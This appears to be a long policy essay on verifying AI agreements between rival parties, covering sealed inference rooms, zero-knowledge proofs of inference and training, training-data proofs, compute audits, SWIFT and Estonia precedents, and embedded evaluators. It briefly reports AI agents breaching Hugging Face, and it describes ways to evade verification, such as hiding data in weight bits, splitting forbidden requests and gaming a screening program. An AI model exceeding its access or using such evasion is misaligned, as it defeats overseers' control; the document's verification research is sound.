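Cankaya tentatively prefers the sealed room but would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. The room is inside A's facility and contains computers that A trusts and computers that B trusts. Its only connections to the outside are one-way links that A can monitor. Suppose B wants to check one answer that A's model gave last March.

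1. B sends in the hashes of the traffic that, according to A's manifest, contains the answer.
2. A loads the recorded traffic and everything needed to repeat the work, such as the weights and software settings.
3. Each side's computers check the traffic against the hashes and reassemble the question and answer.
4. They run the model again and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
5. They check whether the job complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
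6. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, the message can simply repeat the hashes that B sent in.

If A can't produce data that match the hashes, it fails the check outright. A different answer in step 4 is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a lie about the job, a wrong setting or a faulty machine. If the two sides' computers give different results, nothing leaves the room until the parties have investigated.

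This design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. But B's computers must be powerful enough to run a frontier model, and machines that complex are hard even for their owner to secure. Cankaya would therefore control them with a much simpler device, which could check that both parties had signed a program before the computers ran it.

Some of the necessary engineering already exists. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site with one-way links and strict internal partitions, and concludes that builders could start today with proven technology. But that design protects an owner's weights from thieves, and does not address whether a rival would believe the result of a check run inside the site.

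Harack and colleagues propose running the confidential checks in a separate "mutually verified" data center, whose hardware and code both sides have verified. Ordinary data centers would contain simple, narrow-purpose verification hardware, and one verified center could serve many of them. But the parties would again have to trust the same complex chips, and A might have to send its secrets to the center, whereas in Cankaya's design confidential data never leave A's facility, even in encrypted form.

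### Wiping the machines

After a check, B's computers may still hold A's weights. One remedy is a full version of the memory challenge, in which the computers must overwrite everything they store with random data and then return all of that data. A could also insist that B's computers never leave the room. Wiping would be useful in the rest of the facility too, because a hidden training run has to store its partly trained weights somewhere.

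Wiping is still slow. In a first test, Amodo took about a day to wipe one rack and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes of storage, enough for 50 copies of a two-terabyte model. Keeping storage drives out of the rack would remove most of this leftover space and might shorten the wipe to less than an hour.

### Why an honest answer may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips, and even the same chip under a different load, may add the numbers inside a model in different orders. The effect is usually tiny. But when two words are almost equally likely, it can change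 which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

One solution is to fix the order of the operations. Cankaya describes a system called Verde that does this with 32-bit numbers and gets identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU. Frontier models usually use shorter numbers, which are faster to process. DeepSeek's repeatable software suggests that these models can produce repeatable results without losing much speed, but B also needs to get the same results on computers it trusts. If B is China and insists on Chinese chips, those chips will have to imitate how Nvidia's chips round numbers.

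Random sampling would make even slow imitation affordable. Suppose B's computers need ten times the original computation to repeat a request, and A's need the same amount as before. Checking one request in 10,000 would then add

(10 + 1) ÷ 10,000 = 0.11%

to the facility's work. Accepting near matches instead would reopen the leak through A's choice of tokens.

### Repeating part of a training run

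A training run is harder to sample because it is one long job. A would have to save the model's state at intervals, so that B could pick two neighbouring saves and have the room recompute the steps between them. Suppose the 29-day run on all 100,000 chips saved its state every minute. That would create about 42,000 segments, and 59 random picks would give B a 95% chance of catching A if 5% of them were false. Repeating 59 minutes of work would take a room with 1,000 chips about four days. Storage would be a bigger problem. The saved state of a trillion-weight model might take up 10 terabytes, so 42,000 saves would need 420,000 terabytes. Saving once an hour would need only 7,000 terabytes, but the room would then need eight months to check 59 picks.

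Even if every segment repeats correctly, A might have invented the run, for example by presenting pieces of several runs as one. Baker and colleagues suggest extra tests, such as changing the data or weights and checking that the result changes as expected. B could also use its count of A's chip-hours to limit the computation A had available for a forgery. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would be enough.

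### Telling training from inference

A site that has promised to do only inference may be easier to check. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that would not require A to reveal confidential information. The paper argues that inference naturally has a property it calls compartmentalization, and that frontier training cannot have it.

The difference is in how much information it takes to reproduce an output. To reproduce an answer, the room needs the fixed weights and code, which A committed to in advance, and the user's input. With about 200,000 possible tokens, each token takes 18 bits, so even a million-token input is only about 2.3 megabytes. Training changes the weights. To reproduce a late step in a run, the room would need one of two much larger inputs:

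- It could start from the partly trained model, which at 10 terabytes is over four million times larger than the million-token input.
- It could start from the original weights and repeat the whole run. If the run had used a trillion tokens, this would take a million times as much input, as well as all the computation so far.

B could therefore limit the input and computation behind each output, and hidden training would far exceed that limit. A might try to stay under it by training only a small set of extra weights, so B would have to set the limit low. The paper argues that a data center could not pass the checks during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade them. The example facility could use this test only on machines set aside for inference, since both parties also want to train models there.

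### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of the sealed room. The prover translates the computation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2. The computation is correct if and only if the two sides of every equation are the same polynomial.

The verifier can detect this without repeating the work. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) have the same value for at most d choices of x. So the verifier picks x at random and asks for the value of each side. If the degree is a million and there are 10^30 choices of x, a false equation passes with a probability of at most

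10^6 ÷ 10^30 = 10^-24.

The prover has to commit to its polynomials before it learns x, because otherwise it could invent values that fit. It also mixes in random numbers, so the values it reveals disclose nothing about the weights. In practice, a hash of the commitments usually determines x, so the prover can make the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Some proofs of a computation reveal information about it. *Sable* (2026) produces exact proofs of inference that a verifier can check without the weights, but the proofs reveal some intermediate values.

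### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for proving inference, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to check which model answered them, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights and can then prove that a particular reply came from them.

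Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly released Meta model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, which means FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

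A proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, by which Anthropic means reading the same text with vLLM, a widely used inference program. If A proved one request in 10,000, chosen by B, the extra GPU time would be

70 ÷ 10,000 = 0.7% to 95 ÷ 10,000 = 0.95%.

These figures assume that A proves requests in batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the speed falls from 111 to 17 tokens per second when the system handles one request at a time, which would raise the overhead to about 4.5% to 6%. B doesn't need the proofs immediately, so A could wait for a full batch.

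B might not even need one request in 10,000. If 0.1% of A's replies were false, 3,000 random proofs would give B a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 could produce them in

3,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 28,000 seconds, or about eight hours.

Larger models and longer requests would take more time, but sampling makes the overhead of proofs a much smaller obstacle than it would seem from the factor of 70 to 95.

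### The model in the proof is not quite the model in use

FlashProve's main weakness for B is that it proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services use rounded decimal numbers and often pick tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The two versions' answers may still have been similar, since even if they agreed on 99% of tokens, a 500-token reply would have less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. But B could not treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating if nearly every honest reply failed to match.

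A could serve the whole-number version to its users, so that the proofs covered what ran, or B could tolerate some differences and have less assurance. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song, an independent researcher, tries to prove the ordinary calculation directly. The method samples small blocks of the calculation and allows for the rounding error in each one. It starts each check from the block's own recorded inputs, so errors do not build up across blocks. In about 3.8 million test checks on five models, it never rejected honest work.

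However, its default settings would let a provider skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. That might be acceptable to a customer who wants to know which model is answering, but A could use the replaced tokens to smuggle data out of the building. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has also produced full proofs only for small models. The proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

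FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, roughly a page or two of text. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time needed to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. B would have to trust the verification software too. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a slow version of that software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the faster version agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

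### Proofs of training

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Each training step also requires calculating the error and updating the weights, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Liang, Guo and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current methods.

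The developer can instead prove how well the finished model predicts a test text. The developer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the text, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. For the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers, the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Such a proof could help B check a model's capabilities, but it would not show how much computation the training took, so B could not use it to enforce the limit of 10^26 operations.

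*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, 2026) proposes a design that would prove facts about a training run, including how much compute it used, while adding less than 10% to the cost of training.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | Sealed room | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking a request | One repetition on each side's computers, or more if the chips differ | 70 to 95 times ordinary processing with FlashProve |
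| Maturity | A design that relies mostly on existing parts | A working prototype for short inference requests; nothing comparable for training |
| Secrecy | B's computers process A's data in readable form, but only inside the room | The data stay on A's computers, though FlashProve reveals the architecture |
| What A must trust | The walls, guards, one-way links and memory wipes | The mathematics, and its own software not to leak secrets |
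| What B must trust | Its own computers, and the guards who stop A from tampering with them | The mathematics and its own verification software |

The sealed room is more practical for training and long requests. Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a party that refuses to let a rival's computers near its weights. The parties could use both, perhaps with proofs for A's most secret models and the room for everything else.

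Neither method would replace the network taps. Song notes that a proof shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU performed it. A could supply a valid proof for every declared reply while using other chips to train a secret model, so B would still have to match the declared work to the recorded traffic and the available machine time.

### When a correct computation is still forbidden

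A could run an approved model exactly as declared and use it for fraud or a covert influence campaign. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect.

Cankaya suggests that automated inspectors could search the reconstructed conversations inside the sealed room for forbidden uses. They would make mistakes. If they screened a million requests a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would raise ten false alarms a day, and resolving each might require a person to read A's confidential data. A could also split a forbidden project into many requests that each look harmless. With zero-knowledge proofs, A could in principle prove that an agreed screening program had approved a conversation. But if A had a copy of the program, it could try different wordings until one passed.

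Correct inference can also be part of a forbidden training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to favour whatever worked. Producing the attempts is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that produces them on the 95% of its compute that is under verification and calculates the updates on the other 5%, in secret data centers. Every attempt would pass recomputation. But to keep learning from new attempts, the developer would have to keep loading updated weights onto the monitored machines. B could notice this if the agreement listed which weights A may run, but not if A were free to replace its models.

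## What can be verified about shared data?

If A removes 5,000 chips from the shared facility, B can find out by counting the rest. Checking the files won't show B whether A has copied the pooled dataset, because copying leaves every file in place. Copying can also be quick. If the dataset held ten million hospital records from both parties, at about 10 kilobytes each, a fast drive could copy all 100 gigabytes in a couple of minutes. B therefore needs evidence of what people and machines did with the data.

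Suppose also that the agreement lets the parties train models that diagnose disease, but forbids using the records to set insurance prices. B might then want to check four claims:

- A trained a joint diagnostic model on all the records, including B's.
- A did not train its other models on them.
- Nobody used the records for anything except diagnosis.
- A deleted all its copies when the agreement ended.

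B can test the claim about the joint model fairly well. No test can establish that every copy is gone.

### Proving that a model learned from particular data

B could start by testing the finished model. Models usually predict their training data better than similar data they have not seen, so unusually good predictions on the hospital records would suggest that A used them. *idSCD* (2026) describes a more elaborate test that examines the model's weights, but cautions that the results are statistical evidence, not proof. This test could also expose confidential facts about A's other training data, so A might refuse it.

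A record of the training run gives stronger evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that lets a developer show a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's version, A gives B the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). B then makes three checks.

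1. B checks the starting weights and the order of the data. A must calculate both from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one record would change them completely, so A cannot train a model first and then search for an innocent dataset that would explain it.
2. B looks for traces of recent data. Just after a model trains on a record, it predicts that record unusually well, and the effect then fades. Each checkpoint should show this effect for the data that A says came just before it.
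3. B retrains a few segments between checkpoints, as in the sealed room, but accepts small rounding differences.

The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million weights. Looking for traces in 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, before any retraining. The method exposed a false record that joined two separate runs, and another with checkpoints invented by blending genuine ones. It also flagged segments in which the developer had secretly skipped some of the data, even as little as 5%. If A had left out B's half of the hospital records, B would probably notice.

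Later designs address some of the remaining weaknesses. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to its checkpoints before the auditors choose which segments to repeat. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces retraining with zero-knowledge proofs of each step, which would let A keep the data private, but it covers only adjusting a limited set of weights in an existing model.

Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer does not know the training data in advance.

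### Proving that a model did not learn from it

B can prove that A used the hospital records by finding them in one part of a training run, but to prove that A did not use them, B needs a complete account of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes how a developer could easily cheat by training on its own private data first, then on the trust's data, and presenting only the later part. The verifier therefore has to check that the run began with random weights and follow an unbroken chain of checkpoints to the finished model.

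Small additions of undeclared data during training are hard to detect. Choi and colleagues added such data to one segment of a run, and their test for traces missed it because the test covered only the declared data. But the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. B, however, knows exactly which records A is not supposed to use, so it could check whether any of A's checkpoints suddenly became better at predicting them. This might catch heavy use, but probably not the use of a few records.

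In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Software on the trainer's computer stores short fingerprints of the data, the weights, and the running totals that the training program uses to calculate updates. The fingerprints after one step must match those before the next, which makes it hard to insert an undeclared step between them. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, the recording and repetition lengthened each step by at most 19%.

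Suppose A secretly adds hospital records to k steps. As with the sampled records earlier, the chance that the software repeats at least one of those steps is

1 − 0.99^k.

At roughly four bytes per token, the dataset contains 25 billion tokens. If one step processes 50 million tokens, A would need at least 500 steps to use everything, and the software would have a 99.3% chance of catching it. But A could fit 20,000 records into a single step, with only a 1% chance of detection. Liu and Sharma caught damaging amounts of false data almost every time in their own tests, but they spread that data evenly over the run.

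Their method can expose a false claim that data was not used only if the verifier has both the model and the training data, so A and B would have to run that check in a sealed room. The method also relies on a scrambled program on the trainer's own computer, which they assume the trainer cannot copy or alter. That assumption may be reasonable for their main purpose, making machine learning research easier to trust, but it is much riskier when the trainer is a state that controls the computer and has months to study the program.

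Even a complete and honest record can fail to reveal indirect use. A could train a small model on the hospital records, use it to generate ten million realistic imitations, and train a larger model on those. The larger model's record would truthfully list only synthetic data. To trace the data's origin, B would need the smaller model's record too, but A might have trained that model in another building. Training it could take only a handful of chips, too few for B to have much hope of finding by searching for hidden sites.

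### Deciding whether a use was permitted

Finding the hospital records in a model's training data would not settle whether A broke the agreement. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns against treating evidence that a dataset contained something as evidence that its use was unauthorized. It recommends that claims about rights specify who did what, with which material, at what stage and in what institutional setting. B might therefore have to show that A's insurance regulator trained a model on the records to predict each patient's treatment costs. Evidence that A had trained some medical model would not be enough.

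Computers can check some of these details. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the trainer commits to a list of the data's sources and the rules for using them, and proves that each batch of training data followed the rules. A could use this to show, for example, that it had excluded data from patients who refused to take part in research. But the proof would not cover how people used the finished model. A model that predicts disease could help a doctor choose a treatment or help an insurer avoid expensive customers. If the parties care how the model is used, they also have to control access to it.

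### Why B cannot verify every deletion

B can use the memory challenge described earlier to check that a particular machine no longer holds the data. The challenge would not reveal a backup in another building or a drive in someone's pocket. B could ask A to declare every copy and then watch A erase them, but B could not confirm that A had declared them all.

Encryption reduces the number of things to erase. If the parties store the records only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. B would still have to trust that nobody had copied the key or saved a decrypted version while the data was in use.

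Models trained on the data would remain too. The agreement would have to specify whether A may keep them. A would probably resist erasing a diagnostic model that its hospitals rely on, so the parties should settle this before they pool anything.

### Sending the computation to the data

The parties can avoid some of these problems by not giving anyone a copy. The records stay encrypted in one place, and anyone who wants to use them sends in a program.

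1. A proposes a program and states its purpose.
2. Both parties review the program and sign its hash.
3. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, which decrypts the records only for a program with the approved hash.
4. The result waits inside until both parties, or software they have agreed on, approve its release.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a similar procedure for checking training runs. The verifier sees only hashes and chooses which records to examine. A neutral cluster that both sides trust then runs the checks, so the verifier never receives the data, the weights or the training settings.

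For the pooled dataset, this would make A's purpose easier to check because B could read the program before it ran. It would not protect records that A had already seen in readable form, including those A contributed. B would have to encrypt its records before they reached the facility. Since A has custody of the machines, B would still have to worry about the physical attacks on trusted execution environments described earlier.

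The parties also need to limit what information leaves. A table of 50 averages is a few hundred bytes and cannot contain many hospital records. A trained model is a much larger file and may contain some of the data. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that image-generating models can reproduce pictures from their training data when given certain prompts, especially pictures that appeared repeatedly. A model trained on hospital records might similarly reproduce a patient's file.

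A could also hide data in a model deliberately. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and A's program replaces the last bit of each weight with a bit of the dataset. This would probably have little effect on the model's answers, but it would provide

10^12 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^11 bytes, or 125 gigabytes,

which is enough for all ten million records. If the training is exactly repeatable, B could run the approved program again and find that the weights differ. That would not help if the hidden instructions were in the approved program and B's reviewers had missed them.

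A safer rule would keep the model inside and release only its answers. Like the limit on B's pass-or-fail answers, this protects large files better than short secrets. At 1,000 one-kilobyte answers a day, extracting the whole dataset would take about 270 years, but ten answers could contain one patient's complete record.

### The EU-US agreement on payment data

The United States and the European Union have applied some of these controls to bank payment data since 2010. SWIFT is a company that carries payment messages between banks worldwide. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages stored in the United States, for use in counterterrorism. In January 2010 SWIFT divided its storage between a European and an American zone, and the program needed an agreement between the US and the EU to continue. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report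 of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the program works.

The Treasury holds its own copies of the messages it receives, but outsiders can refuse a use at two points. Before SWIFT sends any European data, Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that the Treasury's request is as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts must then enter a reason to suspect a link to terrorism each time they search the data. Overseers can see every search and block it. SWIFT appoints three of them and the Commission appoints one.

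From December 2018 to November 2021, the overseers checked all 29,807 searches. They questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. They checked most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished checking, so they can stop information from spreading even if an analyst has already seen it.

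The EU's review team examined a sample of 20 searches and found no violations. This is weak evidence by itself, because if 5% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have had only a 64% chance of including one. The Treasury also withheld some classified details of those searches. Still, the team checked more than reviewers had a decade earlier, when the European Commission (2012) reported that they had not checked the system or its log files.

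Deletion has been less reliable. The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless an analyst has extracted them in a search. In September 2020 it discovered a copy of some old data that staff had accidentally saved while moving files to new storage, even though auditors had watched the move. The Treasury had deleted the same data from its searchable database on schedule in March, so the copy went unnoticed for about six months. Analysts could not search the copy, and the Treasury deleted it a week after discovering it, with the auditors watching. If cooperative staff and auditors who monitor the system daily can overlook a copy, B should not expect to find one that A has hidden.

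Extracted messages have no fixed deletion date. Analysts look at most of them for a few seconds and never use them again, but the reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete them. In *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the European Commission was satisfied with the safeguards overall but asked for written procedures on keeping such data.

The overseers can block only the searches they see. Some years earlier, the United States was accused of obtaining SWIFT data outside the agreement. According to L24's *EU US agreements commission reports on TFTP and PNR*, the EU's home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, asked for an explanation and welcomed American assurances that this had not happened. When the reviewers raised the matter again in 2022, the Treasury repeated the assurances. In the shared facility, overseers with similar powers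 could stop A from misusing the official system, but B would need other evidence that A had no second copy of the data.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia stores backups of government data in a data center in Luxembourg so that its government can keep running if an attack disables computers at home. The ten datasets that e-Estonia (2020) lists as intended for the data center include the population, land and business registries. Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* calls Estonia's e-embassy the first of its kind and says that Monaco opened a second in 2021.

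Under the *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), Luxembourg provides and protects the premises, and Estonia owns the equipment and the data. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency, and no court may seize the equipment or search the files. Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the governments cannot resolve themselves. Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative.

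Luxembourg therefore has custody of the building but no power to approve or inspect what Estonia does with its data. The agreement forbids uses outside its purpose, but Luxembourg would have to learn of a violation some other way and then negotiate, go to arbitration or give notice. This arrangement suits a backup that belongs to one country but would not suit a pooled dataset, because B wants to see how A uses the pooled records as well as keep A out of B's own data. But B might want similar legal protection for a backup of the records it contributed, in case A shut B out of the facility.

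A protected backup is useful only if the owner can run its systems from it. According to *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (2026), a letter from Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll), only 13 of the government's 122 critical systems could operate from abroad in June 2026. The government had aimed to have all of them ready by early 2027, which the auditors considered unachievable. The figure covers all foreign hosting, including commercial clouds and the embassy. The systems' owners had not set requirements for starting them abroad, restoring them from backups or testing them.

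The auditors also found no guidance on when an agency should use the embassy rather than a commercial cloud such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. The choice affects who can demand the data. The treaty protects files in the embassy from Luxembourg's courts and police, but US authorities could use the data-access laws that Richardson and colleagues describe to demand files from an American company's cloud.

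## What can auditors and resident inspectors establish?

The SWIFT overseers had to judge whether each search fitted its stated purpose, and they could not have done this with any of the instruments described earlier. Suppose A declares a job on 5,000 chips as research into hospital scheduling. Recomputation might confirm every detail of the job, but an inspector could also ask which hospital wanted the schedule, who approved the budget, and why most of the engineers came from a weapons laboratory. Inspectors can also notice gaps in the records, or that an engineer looks at a manager before answering.

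An auditor usually visits to test records that someone else has prepared, while a resident inspector works on site for months and can watch how staff produce them.

### An audit of every GPU-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an audit that would show how much of a company's compute goes into making its models more capable.

1. The company logs every workload, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the user. The entry for a research job also lists the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that it started.
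2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. It then sorts the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the split. It adds any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
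4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19% and idle machines 7%.

At the shared facility, the 60/40 split would be easy to check, because B knows how many chip-hours it received. The auditor would spend most of the time checking how A used its 1.44 million chip-hours a day. Suppose A reports 800,000 for answering users, 400,000 for research, 140,000 for monitoring and 100,000 idle. The idle hours equal about 4,200 chips sitting unused all day, so the auditor would want to see repair tickets and power readings for them.

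The 30 random projects are a better check than they may seem. If A had disguised forbidden work as 5% of the compute in the harmless categories, one batch would include some of it with a probability of

1 − 0.95^30 = 79%,

and two batches would raise this to 95%. But the auditor would still have to recognise the disguise, so A's own description of each project would not be enough.

Dean and Larsen say this basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. They base this estimate on argument rather than a trial audit. In a blog version of the proposal, they add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

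If the error were 6% of the shared facility's chip-hours, it would amount to 144,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 6,000 chips running around the clock. A secret run on 6,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 16 months. So B could learn roughly how A divides its time from an audit this accurate, but would need other evidence to enforce the training limit.

Auditors may find it harder to classify workloads than to count them. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose A's safety team builds a test of whether models can find weaknesses in software. Another team could later use the same test to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and so train the model to find such weaknesses. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long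 as nobody can use the compute classed as harmless to improve capabilities much, but an auditor would still have to judge whether that condition holds.

A cruder rule would be easier to audit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference, so the auditor wouldn't have to judge what each research project was for. The example facility's limit on operations also requires no such judgment, although its rule on the pooled dataset does.

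An auditor also has to check for work that the log doesn't record. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company might do its research with another company's publicly available models. That work would not appear in the first company's GPU-hours.

### Who is already inside the laboratories

Outsiders have recently begun working inside two American AI companies, though none of them audits compute in this way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, started work at the company in October 2026 with access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

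More auditors are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House's statement, gives December 31, 2026 as the deadline for hiring them. The AI blogger thezvi has published the Accord's full text.

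| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, with a different scope for each assessor | The Accord does not specify |
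| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | The Accord does not specify |
| What follows from a finding | METR can publish it | Assessors can publish within their agreed terms, and a board committee receives Transluce's unredacted report | A committee of the company's board must see that the company fixes the problem |

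Of Anthropic's outside evaluators, METR has the widest access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, its six staff have offices and company hardware, and they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. B could not easily accept that exception, since it would need to know at least a model's size to check A's count of operations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

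Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms announced in November were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and says this is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused.

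Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Even good access is of limited use if inspectors don't have time to analyze what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human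 researcher's. The shared facility would produce 144 million records a day, so B's inspectors would also need AI, and they could hardly rely on A's.

None of the published terms lets an outsider stop a training run or a release. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* says testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The Accord relies on each company's board to act, and President Trump called it only "morally binding". OpenAI already had a committee for this before the Hugging Face breach, and thezvi argues that the committee either was not told what it needed to know or failed to act.

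Chinese regulators have firmer legal powers. Zhao told The Indian Express that they can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These powers depend on a company offering a public service, so they may not cover a model it uses only internally. The rules also do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. A Chinese standards committee has asked developers to validate safety during training, but its guidance is not binding.

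The difference between the two systems matters less to a foreign partner than it might seem. If B is the United States, a report from China's regulator still comes from the government that B wants to check. China would have similar doubts about an evaluator that an American company selected.

### Interviews as evidence

Company reviews already include interviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents and answers from key employees, and it tried to indicate which conclusions depended on this nonpublic evidence.

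When rivals inspect each other, interviews would be useful mainly for finding contradictions, whereas in a review of a cooperative company they mostly fill gaps in the documents. Suppose A says that 5,000 chips were out of service throughout March. B's inspectors could pick a technician, a storekeeper and a shift manager at random from the staff list and interview them separately on the same afternoon. That many broken chips would have meant crates of spare parts and weeks of overtime. The three could agree in advance to say the chips had failed, but they might not think to agree on where the crates went. The inspectors could then compare their answers with delivery records.

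Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, but the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Better lie-detection technology might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that it could be abused. Interviewees may also contradict each other innocently because people forget things.

### Whistleblowers who fear the state

An interviewer has to find the right person, whereas a whistleblower comes forward. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret training run and that each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is

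1 − 0.99^200 = 87%.

If only 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks falls to 18%. It is also 18% if 200 people know but fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 0.1%.

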